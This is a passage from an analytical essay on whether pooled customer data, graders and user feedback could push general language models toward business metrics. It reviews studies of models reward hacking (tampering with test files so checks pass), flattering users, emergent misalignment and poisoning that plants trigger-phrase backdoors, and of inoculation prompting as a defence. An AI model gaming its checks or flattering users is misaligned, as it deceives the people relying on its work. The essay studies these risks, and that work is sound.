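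In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 Wikipedia edits in which a volunteer group added sourced facts about animal welfare to articles on companies, politicians and other subjects. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, on 118 passages from these edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They estimated how much each passage had helped the model predict a set of questions about animal welfare. In all five runs, the ten most helpful passages came from the volunteers. For other questions about the same companies and people, about half of the top ten came from the volunteers, as expected by chance.

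The experiment by Brazilek and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that a small editing campaign shapes how language models handle its topic. The edits made up half of the training set, but would be a tiny fraction of the billions of documents in a real one. The random passages had nothing to do with animal welfare, so any text on the subject might have worked as well as the volunteers' own. The experiment also measured how well the model predicts text, and changes in that may not affect what a chatbot tells people. For pooled customer data, the most relevant finding is that the influence was limited to the topic of the edits. If the influence of customers' preferences were similarly limited, the shop's data would affect support chats and little else. But a tone is less tied to a subject than a fact about cage-free eggs, so it might affect other conversations too.

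*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to expect small signals to spread. It reports that a few hundred rated exchanges changed what a model with 7 billion parameters told people in quite different contexts, despite the common assumption that pooling dilutes any one user's influence. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 250 documents were needed to plant a hidden response to a trigger phrase in models of very different sizes. But planted data is a poor guide to the effect of preferences spread thinly across many customers, which have no trigger and must compete with the rest of the data.

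### Graders as ready-made rewards

Graders would help the case more than anything else customers can share, because a grader is already a reward function, the r in the equations above. A shared prompt gives the provider a question, and a resolved ticket adds the customer's reward for one reply. With a grader, the provider can compute the reward for any reply to the prompts the grader was built for, including new replies from a new model.

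OpenAI's *Graders* describes a few standard parts that customers use to build graders. A grader can check for an exact string, measure how closely the output resembles a reference answer, get a score from another model, or run the customer's own Python code. For reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer can combine several of these in a formula. The shop might have a model estimate how likely a reply is to settle the complaint, use a string check to confirm that the reply offers no refund, and average the two scores. A polite refusal could then score as high as 1, but a reply offering a fair refund could score no higher than 0.5.

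OpenAI also advises customers to write graders that give smooth scores rather than a pass or a fail, so that training can reward small improvements. Smooth scores make a customer's grader a better reward for training the private copy, and would do the same for training a general model.

No public document shows that OpenAI has used customers' graders this way. OpenAI might only read them to learn what customers care about, or use them to test a finished model. The claim that it might train a general model on them is an inference from what graders are.

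If it did, the graders' flaws would matter as much as what they were meant to reward. A grader written in Python has no network access, so it cannot look up whether the buyer came back to the shop. Even with access, it could not find out, because no buyer has received the new reply. The shop has to score something visible in the text and hope that it predicts whether the buyer will return. OpenAI warns that a model can learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses, scoring well with the grader and poorly with human experts. When the model is a private copy, the damage is limited to the customer who wrote the grader.

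These weaknesses might not cancel out in a pool. OpenAI lets customers choose judges from only nine models, all its own. If those models tend to overrate long or confident answers, thousands of graders written for unrelated businesses will have the same bias. That bias would be part of c, the common effect, even though no customer wanted it.

Many graders have nothing to do with sales or closed tickets. OpenAI's example checks whether a model has extracted a name and an email address correctly. Rewarding a general model for correct extraction would make it more accurate, and graders of this kind would dilute any preference for business outcomes that the pooled graders share. The case holds only if a substantial share of graders resemble the shop's, and the mix of graders is not public.

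OpenAI is also getting fewer new graders as it closes its evaluation and fine-tuning products. It could still use graders that customers have already shared, but it would have to get new ones some other way, such as through a direct arrangement with a large customer. Relying on a few large customers would bring back the problem of unequal weights, and their individual aims might no longer average out.

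## The case that pooled data stays weak

Few customers share graders, so most of the pool is ordinary traffic. This traffic rarely shows outcomes, leaves out many large companies, probably makes up a small share of a provider's training data, and includes the customers' own instructions. Each is a reason to doubt that small customer signals add up to much.

### Missing outcomes

OpenAI could have a model practice on the blender conversation or imitate its reply. But it could not reward the replies that closed tickets, because the mark showing that a ticket was resolved stays in the shop's ticketing software.

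Playground ratings, graders and fine-tuning examples do include a judgment. But the ratings come from developers, and OpenAI is closing the products that generate the other two.

A provider could also guess the outcome from the buyer's next message, counting "ok, thanks" as a success and "let me talk to a person" as a failure. Suppose it guesses wrong a fraction q of the time, at random. The covariance between a behavior b and the guess is then

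Cov(b, guess) = (1 − 2q) × Cov(b, true outcome)

With 30 percent of the guesses wrong, 40 percent of the signal survives. A large pool could still reveal its direction.

The errors would probably be systematic, though. A buyer who politely gives up looks just like a satisfied one, so training on guessed outcomes would reward replies that end conversations pleasantly, whether or not the shop gained anything. Since transcripts seldom show sales or retention, the missing labels are a good reason to doubt that pooled traffic pushes models toward either, but a weaker reason to doubt that it pushes them toward whatever makes people sound content.

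How much customers use each model also gives some evidence of which works better for them. If the shop tries a new model and moves all its traffic there, the new model probably did better by the shop's own measure. But the switch reflects the model's overall performance, so it can influence what a provider releases without showing which reply was better. The provider can also see the switch in its billing records, without any data-sharing program.

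### Missing customers

A retailer that tests every wording of its checkout chat is probably large, and large companies are the most likely to be missing from the pool because Enterprise and zero-retention accounts are excluded. By default, OpenAI also doesn't train on data from its business versions of ChatGPT, including those for healthcare, universities and teachers.

How much this matters depends on how different the remaining customers are. Suppose the taste for confident replies has a covariance of 0.03 with reward among customers who manage closely by metrics and 0.01 among everyone else. If each group supplied half the traffic, the average would be 0.02, the figure used earlier. If the exclusions cut the metric-driven group to a tenth of the pool, the average would fall to 0.012. The push would be 40 percent weaker, and detecting it as clearly would take nearly three times as many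 customers. But it would still point the same way, and would disappear only if small developers had no such taste at all.

No provider has published who is in its pool, so this is hard to settle. A two-person company with a companion app may track its returning users more closely than a bank tracks its chat ratings. A student who uses free tokens to sort old emails has no business metric, and free tokens probably attract many such people. The exclusions likely weaken the signal, but there is little reason to think they remove it.

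OpenAI says Enterprise customers cannot share inputs and outputs. For evaluations and fine-tuning data, it says only that the sharing setting is unavailable to "certain organizations", and names those with zero data retention. Some large companies may therefore have been able to share their graders but not their chats.

### Dilution

When a provider trains a model to imitate customers' replies, those replies compete with the rest of the training set. Suppose a share α of the examples comes from the pool, and a habit appears in a fraction p₁ of the pool's replies and p₀ of the others. A model that copies the overall frequency will show the habit at a rate of

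(1 − α)p₀ + αp₁ = p₀ + α(p₁ − p₀)

The pool shifts the habit's frequency by α(p₁ − p₀), where α is the pool's share of the training examples and p₁ and p₀ are the habit's rates inside and outside the pool. Suppose the pool supplies 1 percent of the examples, and 10 percent of its replies offer a voucher instead of a refund, while none of the others do. The shift is then 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 percentage points, so the model would offer one more voucher per thousand replies.

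Models roughly reproduce the frequencies in their training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent.

The formula also assumes that the model cannot distinguish the pool's examples from the rest. Support chats are easy to recognize, so the model might instead offer vouchers in 10 percent of support chats and in no other conversations. The average shift would be the same, but the shift in support chats would be a hundred times larger.

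In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this kind of concentration with deliberately harmful data. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

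They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25 percent, and it was still 22 percent when insecure code made up only a fifth of the data. Dilution therefore reduced misaligned answers far more than the formula suggests in ordinary conversations, but far less in conversations that resembled the insecure code. However, the formula describes habits that the data demonstrates directly, and these answers went beyond anything in the training examples.

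Further training on good data helped more. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful chats. Afterward, only 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, even with the coding format.

Commercial models also pick up accidental links of this kind. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd model behavior to separate batches of training data, each with its own formatting and phrasing. One example was rejecting true facts when a question came in a particular format. They found miscalibrated behavior in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. Pooled customer traffic could be another such batch.

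The dilution formula doesn't necessarily apply to reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more common, however rare it was at first. In the idealized training described earlier, a behavior's odds are multiplied by e^(βd), where d is its reward advantage and β is the strength of the training. If the model starts with one voucher per thousand replies, as in the example, and βd is 7, the odds grow about 1,100-fold and the model offers vouchers in 52 percent of its replies.

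*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a jump of this size. The researchers gave models arithmetic puzzles along with a small test program that checked the answers. A model could solve the puzzle or tamper with the files so that the test passed anyway. The researchers collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the roughly 15,600 that passed. In about 1.2 percent of these, the model had cheated. The filter had the same flaw as the shop's resolved mark, because it checked only whether the test had passed, not whether the model had solved the puzzle.

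Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on the o4-mini solutions before reinforcement learning. Their cheating rates started near zero. During reinforcement learning, the rates rose to between 80 and 90 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96 percent of puzzles in a final test. But Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

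The share of cheating examples still mattered. Khalifa and colleagues varied it in a further test with three small models and 2,000 examples. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate leveled off at about 19 percent when cheating solutions made up 5 percent of the examples, and at around half when they made up 10 or 20 percent. With Llama 3.2 3B, the share changed only how quickly the cheating rate reached about 80 percent.

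These experiments gave full reward for cheating. If a provider's later rewards do not depend on vouchers, reinforcement learning should not amplify them, and dilution should hold. However, the pool is not always a small share of the data. For example, customers wrote all the prompts for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

### Learning to do it when told

The remaining argument is that a model may learn to pursue a customer's aims only when instructed to. Those aims usually appear in the customer's system prompt, the standing instructions it sends with each conversation. If the shop uses its system prompt to tell the model to offer vouchers before refunds, training on the shop's chats may teach the model to offer vouchers when told to, which it could mostly do already, but may not teach it to offer them to everyone.

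Two groups published evidence for this in October 2025, using a technique called inoculation prompting. They took training data that demonstrated an unwanted behavior, added an instruction asking for that behavior, fine-tuned a model on the result, and tested it without the instruction. Neither these studies nor the follow-up experiments below used customer traffic. Their data included math problems, insecure code, restaurant reviews and Reddit replies.

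Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Without an added instruction, the model learned to do both. When every training example included "You always speak in Spanish", it answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish but not in capitals. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and adding the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half made the model reliably answer in French.

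Tan and colleagues then tried to prevent emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and odd artistic tastes. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases. But the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. The researchers suggest this may be because the instruction described general malice rather than insecure code.

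Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four small open models, each with a different unwanted habit:

- Qwen 2 7B learned to write code that passed only the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, it ended up solving more problems correctly than before training, although every training example was a hack.
- Llama 3 8B learned to give restaurant reviews a higher score if they mentioned ambiance. The best instruction restored most of the accuracy that this false pattern had cost.
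- Gemma 2B learned to tell users that their math was right. Most instructions stating that the user was correct reduced this, but changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.
- Another copy of Qwen 2 7B learned to write persuasive but abusive replies to Reddit posts. Asking for a very mean reply during training made the model less abusive afterward.

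Wichers and colleagues offer a simple formula for why this works. If training brings the model fully up to the level of the behavior in the data, then

change without the instruction = k × (level in the data − level the untrained model shows when instructed)

Here k is the share of the change that carries over to conversations without the instruction. In a small test of 32 combinations of traits and instructions, k was usually close to 1.

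Suppose 80 percent of the shop's recorded replies offer a voucher. An untrained model offers one 10 percent of the time on its own and 75 percent of the time when the system prompt asks for it. With k = 1, training on the replies would raise the model's ordinary rate by 70 points if the system prompt were left out, but by only 5 if it were included. The argument therefore depends on the provider keeping customers' instructions in the training examples.

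The formula also predicts that the more strongly an instruction brings out the behavior in the untrained model, the better it protects. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two. In preliminary tests, however, the method worked less well as training went on. Two of the six models they tested also became more willing to misbehave when asked.

### Habits that leaked anyway

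A model that has learned to do something only when told may also do it when given a different instruction. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment in models they had inoculated with the evil-assistant instruction. Dubiński and colleagues told similar models to be truth-seeking or honest, and up to 31 percent of the answers were misaligned, depending on the wording of the prompt.

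They found a larger effect with a dataset that taught GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when a prompt used the same unusual format as the training data. They then retrained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the model no longer called itself Hitler when the test prompt omitted the instruction. When the prompt included it, the rate was nearly 100 percent. Prompting with "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made some of the models call themselves Hitler again.

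Customer traffic resembles a milder case, because the provider's own models wrote the replies while following the customer's instructions. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by training GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had written when instructed to answer wrongly. When they repeated the instruction, 11.6 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written the training answers. Harmless and opposite versions of the instruction produced no misaligned answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training examples lowered DeepSeek's rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent.

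Part of the protection may not depend on what the instruction asks for. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated or adapted seven earlier experiments and added irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, to the training prompts. In several experiments, these sentences also suppressed the unwanted habit, because the model had learned to associate the habit with a fixed sentence. When they replaced a single inoculation instruction with thousands of rewordings, the habit often returned, and in the insecure-code experiment the protection disappeared.

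That result matters for a pool, because thousands of shops will phrase "avoid refunds" in thousands of ways. Without fixed wording to tie the behavior to, the model could learn more of it as a general habit. The meaning of the instruction does seem to give some protection, though. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7 percent to 0.3 percent or less, and instructions that asked for the bad behavior worked better than placebo prompts.

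A pool also includes many customers who never ask for the behavior and whose chats don't show it, an advantage that the early experiments mostly lacked. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a version of the method that adds such clean examples. Under prompts that didn't ask for the trait, average leakage was lower than with ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

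Inoculation works much better for some bad behaviors than for others. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on several kinds of bad behavior. The table compares how much of each behavior remained, under prompts that didn't ask for it, after ordinary training and after inoculation with clean examples. The clean examples may account for part of the improvement.

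| Behavior | Ordinary training | Inoculation with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming a stated metric (score out of 100) | 78 | 17 |
| Writing code that only passes the given tests | 96% | 5% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 30% | 18% |
| Harassment (score out of 100) | 25 | 18 |

Inoculation greatly reduced metric gaming, which is the closest of these to the worry about business metrics. It did less to reduce agreement with users, which many businesses may also reward. In OLMo, another open model, the rate of agreement stayed at about 15 percent with inoculation. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* also reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim.

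The instruction could also still trigger misalignment. When Africa and Holmes typed it back in after training models on harmful advice or odd artistic tastes, 12 to 32 percent of the models' answers were misaligned. Replacing the English instruction with an invented token that users cannot type cut the rate to 8 percent or less. But a provider that trains on customers' own system prompts would be using ordinary English.

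Habits a model learns in training may leak more into situations that resemble the training data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings a suppressed habit back more strongly when the model's internal representation of it is similar to that of the training instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested three prompts containing cues from training, and all three increased misalignment. If the same holds for customer data, habits learned from one shop's data would spread to other shops' support chats before they reached a hospital's.

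All these experiments used at least some supervised fine-tuning, and there is less evidence about reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in its own reinforcement learning. Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic has since used the method to train Claude models, but they also cite work in which it only partly protected against reward hacking. Mallen observes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions have worked well in reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning needed specific ones. If so, a shop's loosely worded system prompt would protect other customers better in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning.

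The biggest difference from customer traffic is that the researchers wrote their instructions to describe the unwanted behavior. The shop's system prompt contains a return policy but nothing about closing tickets. When Wichers and colleagues used unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", the protection was much weaker. Customers' instructions should therefore keep the aims they state from spreading, but they offer little protection against a metric that customers track without telling the model.

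### Why providers pay

If pooled data has little effect, something else must explain why OpenAI gives away millions of tokens a day to get it. The free tokens could partly be marketing, since a developer who builds a product on them may later pay for more. OpenAI could also want the traffic to test its models and see what people use them for, neither of which requires training on the data.

But OpenAI also lists training among its uses for shared data. It presents data sharing as a remedy for developers' limited ability to tailor its models to their needs, so it evidently expects the data to make some difference. The data might make the model better at support chats without making it more inclined to close tickets, which could happen if the model practices on customers' prompts but OpenAI rewards its replies by some other standard. But a pool with enough influence to improve the model's skills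 could also change its habits, and no provider has published evidence that its training improves skills without changing habits.

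## The case that user feedback is a better target than paid raters

If pooled customer data and feedback can change a general model's habits, they could also improve them. Supporters of this view accept that customer signals would influence the model, but they compare that influence with the one it would replace. InstructGPT, for example, relied on the judgment of paid contractors. Training has to rely on somebody's judgment, and the people who rely on the answers seem better placed to provide it.

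Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, based on their work on Meta's chatbot, that paid raters follow guidelines that may not reflect what everyday users care about. Raters also see a question outside the work it came from. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that raters judge in "unnatural scenarios", while real users show what they want by correcting a reply or asking again. Using another model to simulate the user "unavoidably introduces modeling error", Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Real users also have a reason to notice failures, since a programmer who accepts a bug has to fix it later.

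The evidence for this view comes from coding tools and from public logs of chatbot conversations. None of it comes from opted-in API data.

### How Cursor trained its autocomplete

Cursor makes a code editor with an autocomplete model called Tab. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). The programmer, who knows what the code is supposed to do, quickly accepts or rejects each suggestion shown.

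Unwanted suggestions break a programmer's concentration, so Cursor wanted Tab to suggest nothing when it was likely to be wrong. GitHub Copilot had used a separate filter for this. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and that Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 percent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make suggestions only when they were likely to be right.

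In the simplified version that Cursor describes, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when acceptance is at least 25 percent likely. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15. The company can set the threshold at any chosen t by using rewards of 1 − t for accepted suggestions and −t for rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

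Cursor trains Tab in a repeating cycle. It releases a version whose suggestions vary somewhat at random, records which ones programmers accept, computes the rewards, and adjusts the model with a policy gradient method. Because this method needs data from the current version of the model, Cursor has to put each new version in front of users and collect fresh data before adjusting it again. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab would handle roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

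The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted only about 1 percent more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer rejections. If the old acceptance rate was 25 percent, for example, rejections fell by more than a quarter.

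That helps a programmer who is trying to concentrate, and paid raters would have struggled to provide the training signal for it. Whether a suggestion is welcome depends on what the programmer was about to do, which a rater reading the code afterward can only guess.

Cursor has advantages that a provider with pooled API traffic lacks. It owns the editor, so it sees every time a user accepts a suggestion, and it can test a new model on users within hours. The pool mostly contains old replies with no user judgment attached. Tab also does a single job, so its success is weak evidence of what the same reward would do to a model that has to serve hospitals as well as programmers.

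### When the target is also the test

GitHub reports a similar gain from real users. Before it began training on Copilot customers' data, it spent about a year adding data from Microsoft employees. It says the employee data brought "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in multiple languages, but it gives no figures and doesn't explain how it used the data in training.

Cursor and Microsoft both measure success by acceptance, the metric in dispute. Acceptance rose after Cursor rewarded it, which shows that the training worked but not that acceptance was the right thing to reward. Likewise, Copilot's higher acceptance rate could mean that training on Microsoft employees' data made its code better or only made it look more acceptable.

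The acceptance rate can also rise a great deal when a tool filters which suggestions it shows. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), a filter based on developers' behavior raised the rate from 18.4 percent (427 of 2,319 suggestions) to 34.2 percent (486 of 1,422). Most of the increase came from showing fewer suggestions.

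Whether programmers accept code completions is some indication of how useful the completions are. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites earlier research in which acceptance correlated strongly with how productive programmers felt. But the paper's own main metric is the share of all code that comes from completions, which a tool can't raise just by showing fewer of them.

Programmers may also accept suggestions without checking them. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in a first-year Java course an autocomplete tool that occasionally made deliberately wrong suggestions, such as counting down instead of up. Students who pressed Tab more often also accepted more of the wrong suggestions, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). Their acceptance rate had almost no relation to how many tests their programs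 passed (−0.10). Part of the first correlation is automatic, since a student who accepts everything will accept the errors too. Professionals may also be more careful than students. Still, a reward for acceptance would have counted the accepted errors as successes.

### What users say in their next message

A written reply can carry far more information than a keypress. Much of the research on such replies uses WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. The arrangement was much like OpenAI's offer of free tokens, except that WildChat's users were individuals rather than businesses.

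Most user messages don't say whether the model's answer was good. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 82 percent gave no explicit feedback, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. Jin and colleagues used a broader definition of feedback that includes refining a request, and classed about 27 percent of all user messages as new attempts with feedback. Positive feedback was just as rare in their count.

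Peng and colleagues nevertheless built a good reward model from these messages. They had a language model sort the replies by how satisfied the user seemed, discarded the unclear cases, and trained on the remaining 186,000 without any paid comparisons. On a hard test of whether a reward model prefers correct answers to stylish ones, their larger model scored 69.7 percent, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8. Their model trailed seven of those eight on RewardBench, a more general test. This pattern fits the case for real users, who have little patience for long, wrong answers. With the amount of data held constant, data from ten times as many users also produced a better reward model, which is a point in favor of pooling.

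In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got mixed results from training on user complaints. For conversations in which a user had complained, they had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers, one from the original question alone and one with the complaint in view. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set. With WildChat data, using the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, from 6.4 to 6.9 for Vicuna and from 5.8 to 6.3 for Mistral. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users, it lowered scores from 28 to 23 for Vicuna and from 52 to 32 for Mistral. One explanation they offer is that complaints often reveal wishes the user hadn't stated, so a model that learns to anticipate such wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

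Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation. They asked models to revise 1,000 replies that real users had complained about. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70 percent of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89 percent with it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 26 to 53 percent. But when only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, a stronger AI judge preferred that revision just 34 percent of the time for Gemini and 54 percent for Qwen. The judge seemed to favor changes in style.

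Their result is less secure for real conversations than for planted errors. The researchers used a model to judge whether each revision had solved the problem. Its agreement with human checkers, corrected for chance, was only 0.24 out of 1 on real complaints, compared with 0.81 on errors the researchers had inserted into good answers. The test on real conversations also favors revisions made using the complaint, because success means addressing that complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they tested only revision.

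The benefit also depended on how detailed the feedback was. On the planted errors, telling Gemini how to fix the problem raised its success rate by 9 points, while telling it only that a problem existed raised it by 3. An outcome label such as a thumbs-down resembles the vaguer feedback, so a provider that reduces a user's message to a yes-or-no label probably loses much of what made it useful.

### Training on whole conversations

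Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use the message itself. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user objects. The method shows the model that objection and recalculates how likely each token of the original reply would have been. Each token then gets the score

log π(token | conversation, user's next message) − log π(token | conversation)

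where the conversation includes the reply up to that token. Here the words of the explanation become less likely, so they get negative scores, and training discourages them. If the next message is about something else, the scores stay near zero. The user never has to rate anything.

Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge to grade answers to general requests, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 after the model was trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen for their feedback. When it was trained on randomly chosen conversations, its score rose to 50.7, but its score on hard math and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. These effects are modest, though the scores may understate them if AI judges overlook real fixes.

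Jin and colleagues report bigger gains, but much of the improvement did not come from the users' feedback. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite replies that users were unhappy with and trained it to prefer the rewrites. For comparison, they trained another copy on rewrites made without the feedback. An AI judge standing in for the user compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones.

| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original replies | AlpacaEval wins |
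|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites with the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |

The feedback added about 6 points on the first test and almost nothing on the second. The method also relied on a filter to remove bad rewrites and low-quality prompts, and without it the gain on the user-based test shrank to 2.5 points. The filter used a reward model that Peng and colleagues class as conventional, and such models typically learn from human annotators' comparisons. So the users' feedback worked well only after being screened with something close to a paid rater's judgment.

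Some of the noise is dangerous. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Among 186,000 examples, Peng and colleagues corrected 572 in which users had complained about a justified refusal. Without those corrections, their smaller reward model's accuracy at recognizing proper refusals fell from 90 to 29 percent, although the model got better at favoring helpful answers to harmless questions.

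### Failures that users don't report

A provider can learn only from the failures that users reveal. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 WildChat conversations and found failures in 63 percent. In 79 percent of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12 percent had a clearly visible failure, and the rest were mixed.

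Many users sent a single message and never returned, so they had little chance to complain. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50 percent. Some silent users probably did notice a problem, since the most common pattern was an abrupt exit. A provider could try to learn from exits, but satisfied users also leave, so an exit alone doesn't show that something went wrong.

A worse case for this view is what Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, in which the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Training on users' reactions would reward that answer. A paid rater with time to look up the facts could catch the error.

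Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the same opening questions, failures became much less common, but most were still invisible. No user saw those answers, so an AI annotator had to estimate which failures users would have missed.

### Whose verdict counts

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that in Cursor's approach, a higher reward means a better model if "our reward truly captures what users want". This is true by definition, so the difficulty lies entirely in making the reward capture what users want.

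Users don't all want the same thing. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that about half preferred expansive answers and 36 percent concise ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model check whether users' complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 48 percent did. For example, a request for a vegan recipe is useful for training that person's assistant but bad for training a shared model.

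The condition is easiest to meet when the person who judges the output is also the person affected by it. A programmer who presses Tab keeps the code, so acceptance is at least a rough indication of its value to that programmer. In the blender conversation, the buyer uses the model, but the shop marks the ticket as resolved. A provider that trains on that mark learns what the shop wants, and the case for trusting users over paid raters doesn't justify training on it.

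## How much weight a feedback signal needs to change a model

If OpenAI did train on the shop's resolved tickets, the effect would depend on how much weight they had relative to its other rewards. Providers rarely disclose such weights, but Meta did in the study by Han and colleagues, who trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to one kind of user feedback. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a provider getting the balance wrong, but OpenAI has never published the reward weights. In both cases, the feedback came from people using a consumer chatbot rather than from opted-in API data.

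As the earlier calculation showed, the weight that feedback needs to change a model depends on how strongly the provider's other rewards discourage the habit that the feedback favors. If they don't discourage it at all, any weight above zero is enough.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs ratings partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. Meta was therefore using hearts partly as a proxy for retention, a business metric.

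Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They deliberately included about 100,000 hearted replies, or 10 percent of the total, because hearts are rare. It normally takes roughly 100 million messages to produce that many. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the hearted one higher about 85 percent of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone or style.

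They then used it to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, a reward model picked the best, and training made replies like that one more likely. Two other reward models, based on the judgments of paid annotators, scored helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

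| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
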